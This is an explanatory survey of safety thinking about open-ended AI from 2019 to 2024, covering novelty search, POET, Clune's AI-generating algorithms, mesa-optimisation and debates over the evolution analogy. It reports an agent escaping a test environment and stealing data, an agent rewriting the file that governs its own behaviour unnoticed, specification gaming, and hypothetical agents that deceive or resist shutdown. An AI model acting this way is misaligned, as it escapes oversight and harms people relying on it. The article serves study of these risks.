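# Control and creativity in early safety proposals for open-ended AI, 2019 to 2024

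## What is open-ended AI, and what would it mean to control it?

Open-ended AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems that keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. These products, which researchers call artifacts, may be robot controllers, computer programs, game levels, theories or other AI systems. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer picks an objective, such as labelling photographs correctly, writes down a score for it, and lets a computer adjust a program until the score stops rising. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. In what they call open-ended search, the designer sets up the conditions for a creative process, often a population of candidates that vary and multiply, and hopes that complexity and intelligence will emerge among its products.

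The field's boldest hope is that one of those products will be general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person or more so. People value open-ended systems because they surprise their makers, but this also makes them hard to keep safe.

### A robot in a maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) shows the difference between the two kinds of search with a small experiment. A simulated robot has a fixed time to reach a goal in a maze. It has six rangefinders that detect nearby walls and four sensors that indicate the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns these readings into movement. The computer breeds these networks by repeatedly copying the better ones with random changes and testing the copies, so the outcome depends on how "better" is defined.

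Directed search gives a robot a higher score the closer it finishes to the goal. The maze contains dead ends that run towards the goal and then stop, and a robot stuck at the end of one scores well. The real route leads away from the goal for a while, so robots that start along it score worse and leave few offspring. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive because it leads the search in the wrong direction.

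Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere no earlier robot has finished. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours, which in the maze are just the coordinates where notable earlier robots stopped. For each new robot *x* it finds the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, and averages the distances to them:

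$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. A high value of ρ means that the robot ended up in a rarely visited part of the maze. Robots with high values reproduce, and any robot above a set threshold joins the archive, which lowers the score of later robots that finish in the same place. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop. Once robots have finished against all the nearest walls, a robot must get round a corner to finish somewhere new. A robot that gets round one corner and then stalls may be no nearer the goal, but its descendants may get round the next one. Researchers call such an intermediate artifact a stepping stone. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, and directed search in 3.

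Lehman and Stanley still had to decide what counted as different. They compared only the robots' final positions, so two robots that reached the same corner by quite different routes counted as the same. A designer who gives up the objective therefore keeps some control over the search by choosing which differences count.

Quality-diversity search selects for performance as well as novelty by keeping the best solution found in each of many categories, or niches. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a widely used version called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. These features form a grid. The program places some random designs in the cells that match their features, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the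 design there, and tests the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. Some cells may stay empty because a robot of that height and weight may be physically impossible. A design that evolved in one niche can also take over another, which is known as goal switching.

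Both methods eventually run out of interesting things to find. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observe in *Open-endedness*, an essay for general readers, that once a robot has been everywhere in a maze, little of interest is left to discover. To keep going, a search needs a supply of new problems as well as new solutions.

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, was an attempt to supply both. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, replaced the maze with two-dimensional obstacle courses and the robot with a two-legged walker. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and then does three things over and over:

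- It makes new courses by randomly changing old ones whose walkers already cope with them: a wider gap, a taller stump, steeper stairs, rougher ground. It keeps a new course only if it looks neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers. In practice the score on it has to fall between 50 and 300, where 230 is the mark for a solved course. Among the survivors, the most unusual have priority.
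- It trains each walker on its own course, by ordinary directed search.
- It tries walkers on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Courses thus get harder as walkers get more skilled, and POET's walkers crossed terrain that defeated walkers trained on it from scratch. But POET is only partly open-ended. A handful of numbers describes every course it can build, so it can never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET*, a follow-up from 2020, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation. "Open-ended" therefore describes the designers' aim, which a given system may only partly achieve.

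### Why evolution is the model

Researchers in the field take both their methods and their confidence from biology. Stanley and colleagues suggest thinking of life on Earth as a single run of an algorithm that began with something like a single cell and has produced new forms for billions of years. Its solutions also create new problems. Trees, for example, were one way to survive and reproduce, and their existence made giraffes possible. POET copies this feature on a small scale.

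Evolution produced human intelligence, among other things, without selecting for it as a goal. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, therefore treats evolution as an existence proof that a simple, unintelligent procedure can generate general intelligence. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman to show why a more direct route would have failed. If a breeder tried to produce human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on an IQ test, every bacterium would score zero, and the breeder would have no basis for selection until something about as clever as a child already existed.

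The proof establishes that such a process can produce intelligence, but not how much computation it would need. Clune grants that natural evolution used an unfathomable amount. He bets that researchers can isolate what mattered in evolution and skip most of that computation. Earlier attempts to copy nature more literally offer little encouragement. In Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs that Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, parasites evolved, and then programs immune to the parasites. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar worlds all struggled to keep producing novelty.

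The argument also applies to systems that do not use evolutionary methods. Clune insists that other ways of improving a system, including the gradient-based training behind most modern neural networks, could drive the same kind of open-ended process.

### What language models changed

The early systems measured difference with a formula like the one above, which scores a pointless difference as highly as an interesting one. Stanley and colleagues note that a maze search can go on generating jittery new trajectories almost forever. The early systems also varied their artifacts at random, which works tolerably well for the width of a gap but usually breaks a computer program.

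Large language models eased both difficulties. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, point out that a language model can rewrite a program or a task description in ways that make sense, which gives the search a much better source of variation. Because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, it can also estimate which results people would find worthwhile. A language model used this way is called a model of interestingness.

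Hughes and colleagues cite several early systems of this kind. In Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, a language model plans the sequence of tasks and revises its attempts at them, and the system saves successful skills in a library for later use. FunSearch evolves programs that express new mathematical results. Other researchers have used language models both to write variations on a text and to rate their quality and diversity. Using a language model does not by itself make a system open-ended. Under the definition that Hughes and colleagues propose, artifacts must stay both new and learnable for some observer, and a model trained once on a fixed body of data eventually produces nothing new to an observer who has modelled that data.

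The change makes control easier in one way, because a designer can now tell the judge in plain words what to favour, which was impossible with a distance formula. It also makes control harder, because POET was confined to obstacle courses, while a search that writes programs can in principle produce anything a program can do.

### Who raised the question of control

People who built open-ended systems did much of the early writing on their safety. Clune and Lehman both worked on POET. Clune also worked on MAP-Elites, and Lehman worked on novelty search.

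- **2017.** Stanley and colleagues touch on safety in a single paragraph. They suggest that it may be easier to find the conditions under which human values would evolve than to write those values down as mathematics.
- **2019.** Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, makes the case for AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs: algorithms that themselves learn how to produce general AI. He ends with a section on the dangers.
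- **2020.** Ecoffet and colleagues, whose work on the paper was done at Uber, devote a whole paper to the tension between control and creativity. They say openly that they have few confident recommendations, and offer research questions and test problems instead.
- **2024.** Hughes and colleagues, a team of eight at Google DeepMind, argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. They call for work on safety and on open-endedness to proceed together.

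### Four meanings of control

Ecoffet and colleagues' central question is whether and how designers can limit an open-ended search to make its results safe. The proposals that followed from this question have different aims, and a designer can achieve one without achieving the others. The maze robot shows how these aims differ.

One meaning of control is steering what the search finds. A designer might give extra credit to robots that finish in the eastern half of the maze, or periodically look through the results and choose by hand which robots breed. Steering is meant to make the results useful as much as safe. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics may spend its effort on obscure theorems that nobody wants.

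Limiting what the search tries is a stricter demand. Suppose the designer wants no robot that crashes into walls. The designer can easily delete the robots that crash from the final collection, but by then the program may have run thousands of them. Those trials are harmless in a simulation, but a physical robot or a program connected to the internet can do damage while it is being tested. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ask whether a search can find the artifacts people want without ever testing the catastrophic ones, a problem they call selective discovery.

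Another part of control is understanding what the search has made. The networks that novelty search evolved for the hard maze had about 33 connections on average, few enough for a person to trace. A search that invents new kinds of neural network could produce artifacts that are much harder to understand. Ecoffet and colleagues compare explaining such an artifact to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have not yet managed. Understanding also helps people steer the search, since they can hardly give useful direction to a process whose results they cannot follow.

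The last meaning of control is being able to stop the system. Anyone can halt the maze program by closing it, and the robots cannot prevent this. Ecoffet and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the search produces agents that learn and pursue their own aims. Such an agent might care whether it is switched off, and it might keep running after the search that produced it is halted.

POET's designers had control in some of these senses but not in others. They could end a run at any time and watch every walker on video, and the format of the courses limited what POET could generate. But they could not predict which course would be the stepping stone to which skill. Wang and colleagues present that unpredictability as a reason to use the method.

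## Why did the 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms call its own approach more dangerous?

Clune wrote *AI-GAs* partly to recruit researchers. He thought his approach was somewhat more likely than its main rival to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure of this. Near the end, he added that it was also the more dangerous of the two, for reasons that depend on how much of the work he wanted a computer to do.

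### Three things to learn instead of build

In the rival approach, which Clune calls the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as memory, attention and planning, and eventually have to assemble them into one machine. He listed several dozen candidate blocks and expected the assembly to be very hard, because parts that work alone may fail when combined. The ambitious attempts he knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks.

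Clune proposed that computers should learn the parts instead. His precedent was computer vision, where engineers wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand for decades, until networks that learned their own features began to outperform those detectors in about 2012. An AI-generating algorithm would apply the same lesson to the machinery of learning. It would have to learn three things, which Clune calls pillars.

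One is the architecture, which is how a neural network's parts connect. By 2019, programs that search for good architectures had already beaten human designers on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

The learning algorithm, the rule by which a network changes with experience, can also be learned. In an inner loop, a network tries to learn a task, and an outer loop then adjusts the network so that it learns the next task better. Clune and his colleagues used this method to address neural networks' tendency to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones. They let some neurons turn learning up or down elsewhere in the network, and the outer loop found settings that let the network handle 600 tasks in a row.

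The remaining pillar, which Clune considered the hardest, is the supply of training environments, meaning the worlds, problems and rewards from which an agent learns. An agent can improve at virtual football by playing against itself, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry that way, so the program has to keep generating new environments. POET was his group's first step. He admitted that he did not know what to reward such a generator for. His best guess was to favour environments that experienced agents master faster than beginners do, but in which they still have something to learn.

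In 2019 nobody had yet tried to combine the three pillars, so the dangers he described belong to a machine that did not exist.

### A sudden jump

Clune's largest worry was that the approach, by definition, tries to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than people. He argued that this could happen without warning because an open-ended process needs several ingredients at once, and even a great deal of computation achieves little while one is missing. Since nobody knows all the ingredients, a researcher may add the last one without realizing it, on a computer that is already powerful enough. Clune pictured a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find that it has worked. He saw no such risk in giving more computation to a program that plays Go.

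It is doubtful that the missing ingredients do nothing until all of them are in place. Tierra and the other digital worlds that stalled fit that premise, but they fit equally well with a long list of missing ingredients that would each help a little. Clune thought a jump was unlikely any time soon and expected signs of much progress first, but he also held that a large step might come when nobody thought an AI-GA was in sight. He did not estimate the probability of either.

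Readers of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest of AI safety research, discussed this point. One commenter expected the computation to produce steadily better learning algorithms, with no abrupt jump. The commenter thought that one of these would eventually try to deceive people and fail, and that people would then fix the problem or give up the approach. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on clumsy deceivers appearing before skilled ones and on somebody checking for deception. Gradual progress in the algorithm could also have abrupt effects. The search takes far more computation than running any one agent it finds, so its owner would have the hardware to run a great many copies from the first day.

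Shah had a different doubt, which was that simulating enough of the real world's complexity would be very difficult. He thought that complexity had been crucial to human evolution. Another commenter in the Alignment Newsletter thread disagreed, pointing out that one person had written the core of the video game Minecraft in his spare time over two years. Neither had evidence of how much complexity is enough. If Shah is right, the jump is further off, though Clune had suggested getting around the problem by letting the environment generator draw on the internet.

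### Values shaped by competition

Clune also expected people to have less control over the values of a generated AI than over those of a hand-built one. A search keeps whatever does well under the conditions the researcher sets. If the researcher imitates nature and makes agents compete to survive, violence, deceit and cunning may help an agent survive, and the search will then keep agents with those traits, even if the researcher neither intends nor notices it. Clune added that if fierce competition produces general AI faster, or if people merely believe it does, some organisation will have a reason to use it.

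This concern about competition applies only to some designs. POET's walkers never meet, so none can gain by hindering another. Clune's suggestion for judging environments doesn't involve fighting either. Competition also doesn't always favour bad behaviour, and Clune had co-written a 2011 paper on how altruism evolves among digital organisms.

Shah identified a more general problem, which safety researchers call mesa-optimisation. A training process may produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that goal may differ from the one the designers trained it for. Shah observed in the Alignment Newsletter that Clune's programme intends to produce a powerful inner optimiser of this kind, which in most machine learning would be an accident. This concern doesn't depend on agents competing to survive, so it also applies to designs without such competition, like POET, once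 their agents become capable enough.

### Less understanding

The last argument starts from physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." People who assemble a machine piece by piece have some idea what each piece is for, whereas a search produces a finished black box. Clune granted that people would probably learn a good deal about such a system in time. But that might take many years, and for safety they need to understand it around the time AI first becomes very powerful.

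He then conceded much of the point. The networks of 2019 were already opaque, and much larger ones might be so hard to understand that any further opacity would make no difference. His case against the manual path weakens the argument further. He had described the hand-built machine as dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, each probably a black box, and asked readers to imagine debugging it. Its builders would know the purpose of every part and still be unable to explain what the whole machine was doing.

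The argument is stronger for training material. People can at least look at the photographs or sentences an ordinary network learns from. Clune's group had built a Generative Teaching Network, which makes training data for a second network, the student. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real examples, but the generated images looked nothing like digits to people. People who generate whole environments this way may no longer understand what a system learned from or what it learned. Clune noted that confining the generator to a simulator with familiar physics would probably make the resulting skills easier to understand.

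### Different in kind, or only harder?

Safety researchers disputed few of these dangers. Shah thought the agenda was natural to pursue, given how fast computing power was growing, but regretted that Clune called for safety research without proposing any other way to reduce the risks. One commenter could not fit AI-GAs into any existing account of how AI development might end well.

A year later, Shah reviewed the follow-up paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*. He expected safety work for open-ended search to look much like that for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. He saw differences in difficulty but no new kind of problem. That seems right for values and opacity, where designers of an AI-GA face the usual problems with fewer means of solving them. It fits the sudden jump less well,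 because ordinary training on one fixed task has no obvious counterpart to stumbling on a missing ingredient.

### What language models did to the contrast

Large language models fit neither of Clune's paths neatly. People designed their architecture, the Transformer, and the procedure that trains them. The models learned their skills from data, though, and nobody assembled those skills from dozens of modules. Clune wrote that if a few simple building blocks turned out to be enough, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. He also named text generation, along with image recognition and Go, as a task for which no amount of computation would suddenly make a system sentient. Nobody knows whether any model is sentient, but text generation no longer works as an example of a safely narrow task.

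Training on human writing does weaken the fear of wholly alien minds. Clune had expected internet data to help an AI understand people and communicate with them. But human data only determines where a system starts. AlphaGo's successor needed none, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites the original AlphaGo to show how self-play under fixed rules can lead a system into positions human players had mostly never reached. On this account, the same can happen to language models inside a loop of search and selection.

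AI systems have also shown cunning outside simulated struggles for survival. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a protected test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. Nobody found out for several days, according to Schlak (2026) in the *Der Spiegel* article "Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go 'Foom'?"

The contrast has blurred most in AI research itself, where language models now do much of the work of building their successors. If they did all of it, researchers would call the result recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already describing a "larval version" of this in June 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gave figures from inside the company, which makes the Claude models. By May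 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In one recurring test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI. The best result rose from about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

People still choose the goals. Favaro and Clark found that when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best model proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's move had been strong, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations,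 and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This is still some way from an algorithm that generates general AI on its own, but Clune now uses "self-improving AI" as another name for AI-generating algorithms in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build such AI. He told Schlak that such a system had a 10 per cent chance of existing within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five.

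Clune thought hand-built AI safer because somebody would have made each piece. His concession does not cover AI whose code is mostly written by a model, which raises the opacity argument again because people have at best read the pieces. Favaro and Clark report that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. They also warn that the occasional misbehaviour of present models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

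The record so far supports Clune's expectation that signs would come before a sudden jump. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task a model can complete alone rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that. METR then studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, tentatively attributing about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the twofold estimate is uncertain, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nonetheless reads the result as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls that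 extrapolation naive.

Signs are useful only if people can agree on what they mean. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as the models improve. Outsiders have even less evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

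## Why is an open-ended search harder to steer than an ordinary optimiser?

Clune's warnings in 2019 did not specify exactly where a designer loses control. A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues tried to identify this by separating what the designer wants, what the program rewards and what the resulting agents come to pursue, and examining how these diverge. Such divergence can occur in any machine learning system, but they argued that open-ended search makes it harder to manage, partly because the method depends on it.

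### Three levels of objectives

The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the search, such as a robot that walks or a general AI. It includes wishes that nobody bothers to write down, above all that the search should cause no harm.

A computer cannot select directly for what a designer wants, so the designer has to write a rule that decides which candidates survive. Ecoffet and colleagues call the resulting pressure the explicit incentives. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the example of a robot that has to move a mug within a certain time and without breaking anything. An engineer might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects, and deduct points when it is slow or puts the mug in the wrong place. Any such score only approximates what the designer wants, and a search may exploit the difference. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a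 racing game that learned to earn points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call such behaviour specification gaming.

Agent incentives are the aims pursued by the agents a search produces, and they matter once those agents can learn. A maze robot has almost no aims, but a more capable agent might have some, and they need not match the reward that shaped it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a simple example. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and during training every door happens to be red. It may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, since both earn the same reward. If it has learned to look for red things, then in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects it will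 head skilfully for the red objects, even though the reward contained no mistake. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation, and reports that it arose, without anybody designing it, in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate all three levels with biological evolution. Evolution has no designer and no aim, but for the sake of argument they treat it as if somebody had run it to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence, let alone with doing good. Evolution nevertheless produced people, who don't devote themselves to reproduction. They feel hunger, which made their ancestors eat enough, and sexual desire, which led to children. Both desires served reproduction well in the environment where they evolved. Today birth control lets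 people satisfy sexual desire without having children, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

### Rules for an economy

Ordinary optimisers also have gaps between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. But an engineer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy, so the incentive nearly matches the objective. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Lehman and Stanley, for instance, had more success in the maze when they rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new than for getting closer to the goal. Open-ended search thus relies on a mismatch between incentive and objective that safety researchers usually try to remove.

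Ecoffet and colleagues call this indirectness and consider it one of the larger challenges for safety. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, a research funder, or the creator of a multiplayer online game. A regulator's tax on sugar, for example, does not determine what a particular café will serve.

Mistakes in an open-ended search are harder to correct because the designer controls the results only indirectly. An engineer whose classifier mislabels photographs can study the errors, change the score or the data, and retrain it. When an open-ended search produces a dangerous agent, the cause may be a selection rule that acted thousands of generations earlier, on competitors and in environments that no longer exist. Changing that rule may change everything that came after it, so the designer cannot count on removing the danger and keeping the rest.

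The biological evidence that Ecoffet and colleagues collected is mixed. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest, but breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Unlike the people who released the toads, the breeders had the advantage of choosing directly among the animals in front of them. A designer may therefore do better to shape what a search has already produced than to predict what new incentives will produce, provided the products are safe to keep in the meantime.

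In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah was most enthusiastic about a less direct way to steer the search, through the environment in which agents learn. For example, he wanted to know which features of an environment lead agents trained in it to avoid risks. An answer would also help with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another difficulty, which Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, is that guidance may stop working partway through a run because both the agents and their environment keep changing. Safety checks have the same weakness, since one artifact may pass and a later, stranger one from the same run may fail. Sheth and colleagues concede that this does not follow from open-endedness alone, since a system could in principle keep producing new things that are all harmless. But they cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI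 agent that carries out tasks for its user. One copy scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

### Should agents outgrow the incentives that made them?

Most safety researchers want an agent's aims to stay close to the ones its designers intended. In a familiar thought experiment that illustrates why, a superintelligent machine is given the goal of making paperclips and turns the whole planet into them. The machine may understand that paperclips are trivial, but according to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, so this understanding need not change its goal.

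Ecoffet and colleagues accept that people could probably build such a machine. Their most unusual claim is that in open-ended search it may be desirable for agents to transcend the incentives that produced them. Humans are their example. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people also used it to examine their own desires and build institutions with other purposes. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would treat art, justice and most intellectual life as waste. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from humanity's break with the incentive that shaped it.

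Clearly, if the explicit incentive is only a guess about how to get something good, the designer should not want agents to adopt it as their highest goal. It would be bad to release an agent from a simulated struggle for survival that cared only about surviving. But agents can abandon a bad goal without taking up a good one. Humans are an example of one species that took up good goals, as judged by humans themselves.

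### The view from the designer's side

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, imagines a demigod called Ev who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar, a dislike of pain and other sensible drives. She tests them in the Africa of the time, finds that they behave as she wished, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking hormonal birth control, eating ice cream and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Hardly anyone wants to spread their genes for its own sake, since Byrnes argues that people who did would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

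Ev, the imagined designer of humans, has lost control of them, and anyone who builds AI by open-ended search would be in her position. Ecoffet and colleagues tell the same history from the human side. They chose the imagined aim, beneficial general intelligence, after the outcome was known, and they judged what was beneficial by human values, which are part of that outcome. Byrnes observes that Ev could have had many different final goals and still designed the same people. AI agents that outgrew their incentives could be just as satisfied with whatever they had come to value, but this would comfort people only if they happened to share those values.

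Agents produced by an open-ended search might well not share human values. The online discussion *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* takes its title from the observation that human values arose when agents' aims departed from what evolution selected for. One participant worried that a second run of evolution under similar pressures could produce quite different values that served survival equally well. A world that satisfied one set of values might be worth very little by the standards of another.

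Some writers deny that humans have strayed far from what evolution selected for. Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that the right measure is the number of copies of human genes, and that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well on it as a typical species of great ape. He adds that nobody has found the ruins of earlier species that became too clever to reproduce. His critics reply that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the total number of copies grows. One of them imagines a gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than others do, while every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. That gene will spread even if the species dies out. People also knowingly pass up chances to increase the share of their own genes.

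The critics are right about the biology, but Cannell's figure still suggests that agents with aims of their own may go on delivering much of what a designer wanted for a long time. It also weakens the human case as an example of transcendence, because a species that has multiplied so successfully has not moved very far away from reproduction. The count could still fall, however, because birth rates in most countries are now, as Byrnes notes, well below the level that keeps a population stable.

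### Possible replies

Ecoffet and colleagues touch on one answer in their list of subjects for further study. If moral realism is true, some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. Capable agents might then reason their way to the same moral judgements as people, even if very different incentives had produced the agents. Ecoffet and colleagues add that philosophers still debate moral realism.

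This answer requires that moral truths exist, that the agents can discover them, and that the agents then care about them. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, an agent could know what was right and have no motivation to do it. People might not welcome success either, since agents that had found the moral truth could conclude that humans were badly wrong about it.

A more practical reply is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their agents and step in. Byrnes agrees that this makes a considerable difference, but he remains mostly pessimistic because agents that keep learning will discover options that nobody considered when testing them. Supervision also changes the argument for transcendence. A supervisor has to decide which departures from the explicit incentives to allow, and can only do so by asking whether they bring the agents closer to the ideal objective.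 On that reading, agents may depart from the written rule but not from the intention behind it, and most safety researchers would accept that.

Researchers have tried a method called inverse reward design in directed systems. As Rudner and Toner describe it, the system treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what its designers want. Systems built this way act more cautiously in unfamiliar situations and are more likely to seek correction. Nobody knows how to guarantee this behaviour in agents that emerge from a search for novelty or survival.

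### How much does evolution tell us?

Both sides base their whole argument on a single history, that of evolution. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to explain how a trained system could acquire its own goals, but warned in a footnote that the analogy would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope argued that evolution never shaped human values directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward system, and each person's values then grew out of experience. He also argued that evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness. No early human had the concept, so people did not differ in how much they cared about it, and selection requires such differences. Pope preferred to study how individuals acquire values during their lives. Somebody who grew up loving dogs, for instance, is unlikely to use great power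 to rid the world of them. In a rough weighting of the evidence about how training affects an AI's values, he gave human learning about 60 per cent and evolution about 4 per cent.

Human culture made possible a sudden leap in abilities. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, wrote that to repeat this leap for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose goals made no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process that created it, and leave it unsupervised. He compared this to using landmines as hubcaps. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one event does not make the rest of evolution useless as evidence, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* wanted to give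 up analogies and rely on experiments with language models.

Pope's case is the stronger one for ordinary neural network training. It is much weaker against AI-generating algorithms, whose designers would deliberately copy several of the features he considers absurd. An outer search would shape agents that each learn over a lifetime, under incentives such as novelty or survival that have no direct connection with human values. Of the features he objects to, designers could avoid only the lack of supervision. Byrnes had set out the conditions for the analogy with evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). An automated search must do most of the design work and find a complete general intelligence, which the programmers do not understand.

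Byrnes thought that people would not reach general AI by searching among learning algorithms, because the algorithms take so much computation to run that the search would be slow, and because their principles are simple enough for people to work out. Pope also thought such nested searches wasteful. If they are right, other approaches will probably succeed first, but that doesn't mean an open-ended search would be safe if it did succeed.

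The analogy with evolution only partly fits open-ended systems that use language models, because they start from human writing and natural selection did not. Evidence from evolution therefore applies more to the kind of system that Ecoffet and colleagues had in mind in 2020 than to those that researchers have built since.

### Two ways to organise science

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that each want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency largely decides what scientists work on and restricts what they may tell one another. Ecoffet and colleagues expect the controlled society to make much less progress, but the free society may also discover and publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons.

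The comparison makes the drawbacks of each extreme clear but doesn't estimate their size. It also leaves out the options in between, although the same paper mentions real compromises. Security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and scientists working on defences against biological weapons have to decide what to keep secret. Central control can succeed when people already know roughly what they are looking for. For example, the United States built the atomic bomb in a secret, tightly managed project that drew on decades of openly published physics.

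The imaginary agency also controls both what people investigate and what they share. A designer of an open-ended search can separate these controls. The designer could, for example, exclude certain robots from testing and still let every permitted design spread from one niche to another. But the computer search is harder to control in one respect. Scientists usually have some idea when their work is becoming dangerous, and they have to live in the society it would harm, while a robot controller or a piece of code has no such knowledge or stake.

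Ecoffet and colleagues offered "few confident recommendations" for making open-ended search safe, saying that researchers had hardly studied the problem and that the evidence supported no firm conclusion. They did not say how much freedom a search should have, and they did not know whether designers could reconcile creativity with control at all. They proposed experiments instead of safeguards, some on steering a search and others on predicting and understanding what it produces.

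## What did the 2024 paper on superhuman AI add?

Ecoffet and colleagues had asked whether people could control an open-ended search. Four years later, Hughes and colleagues argued that superhuman AI will have to be open-ended. They also defined open-endedness formally and used the definition to argue that a system is unsafe if people can no longer learn from what it makes, and that such a system has also stopped being open-ended for them.

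### Why superhuman AI would have to be open-ended

In the 2024 paper, superhuman AI means a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any person can. Human knowledge and technology grow because people keep inventing things and building on earlier inventions. To outperform people, a superhuman system would have to do this too.

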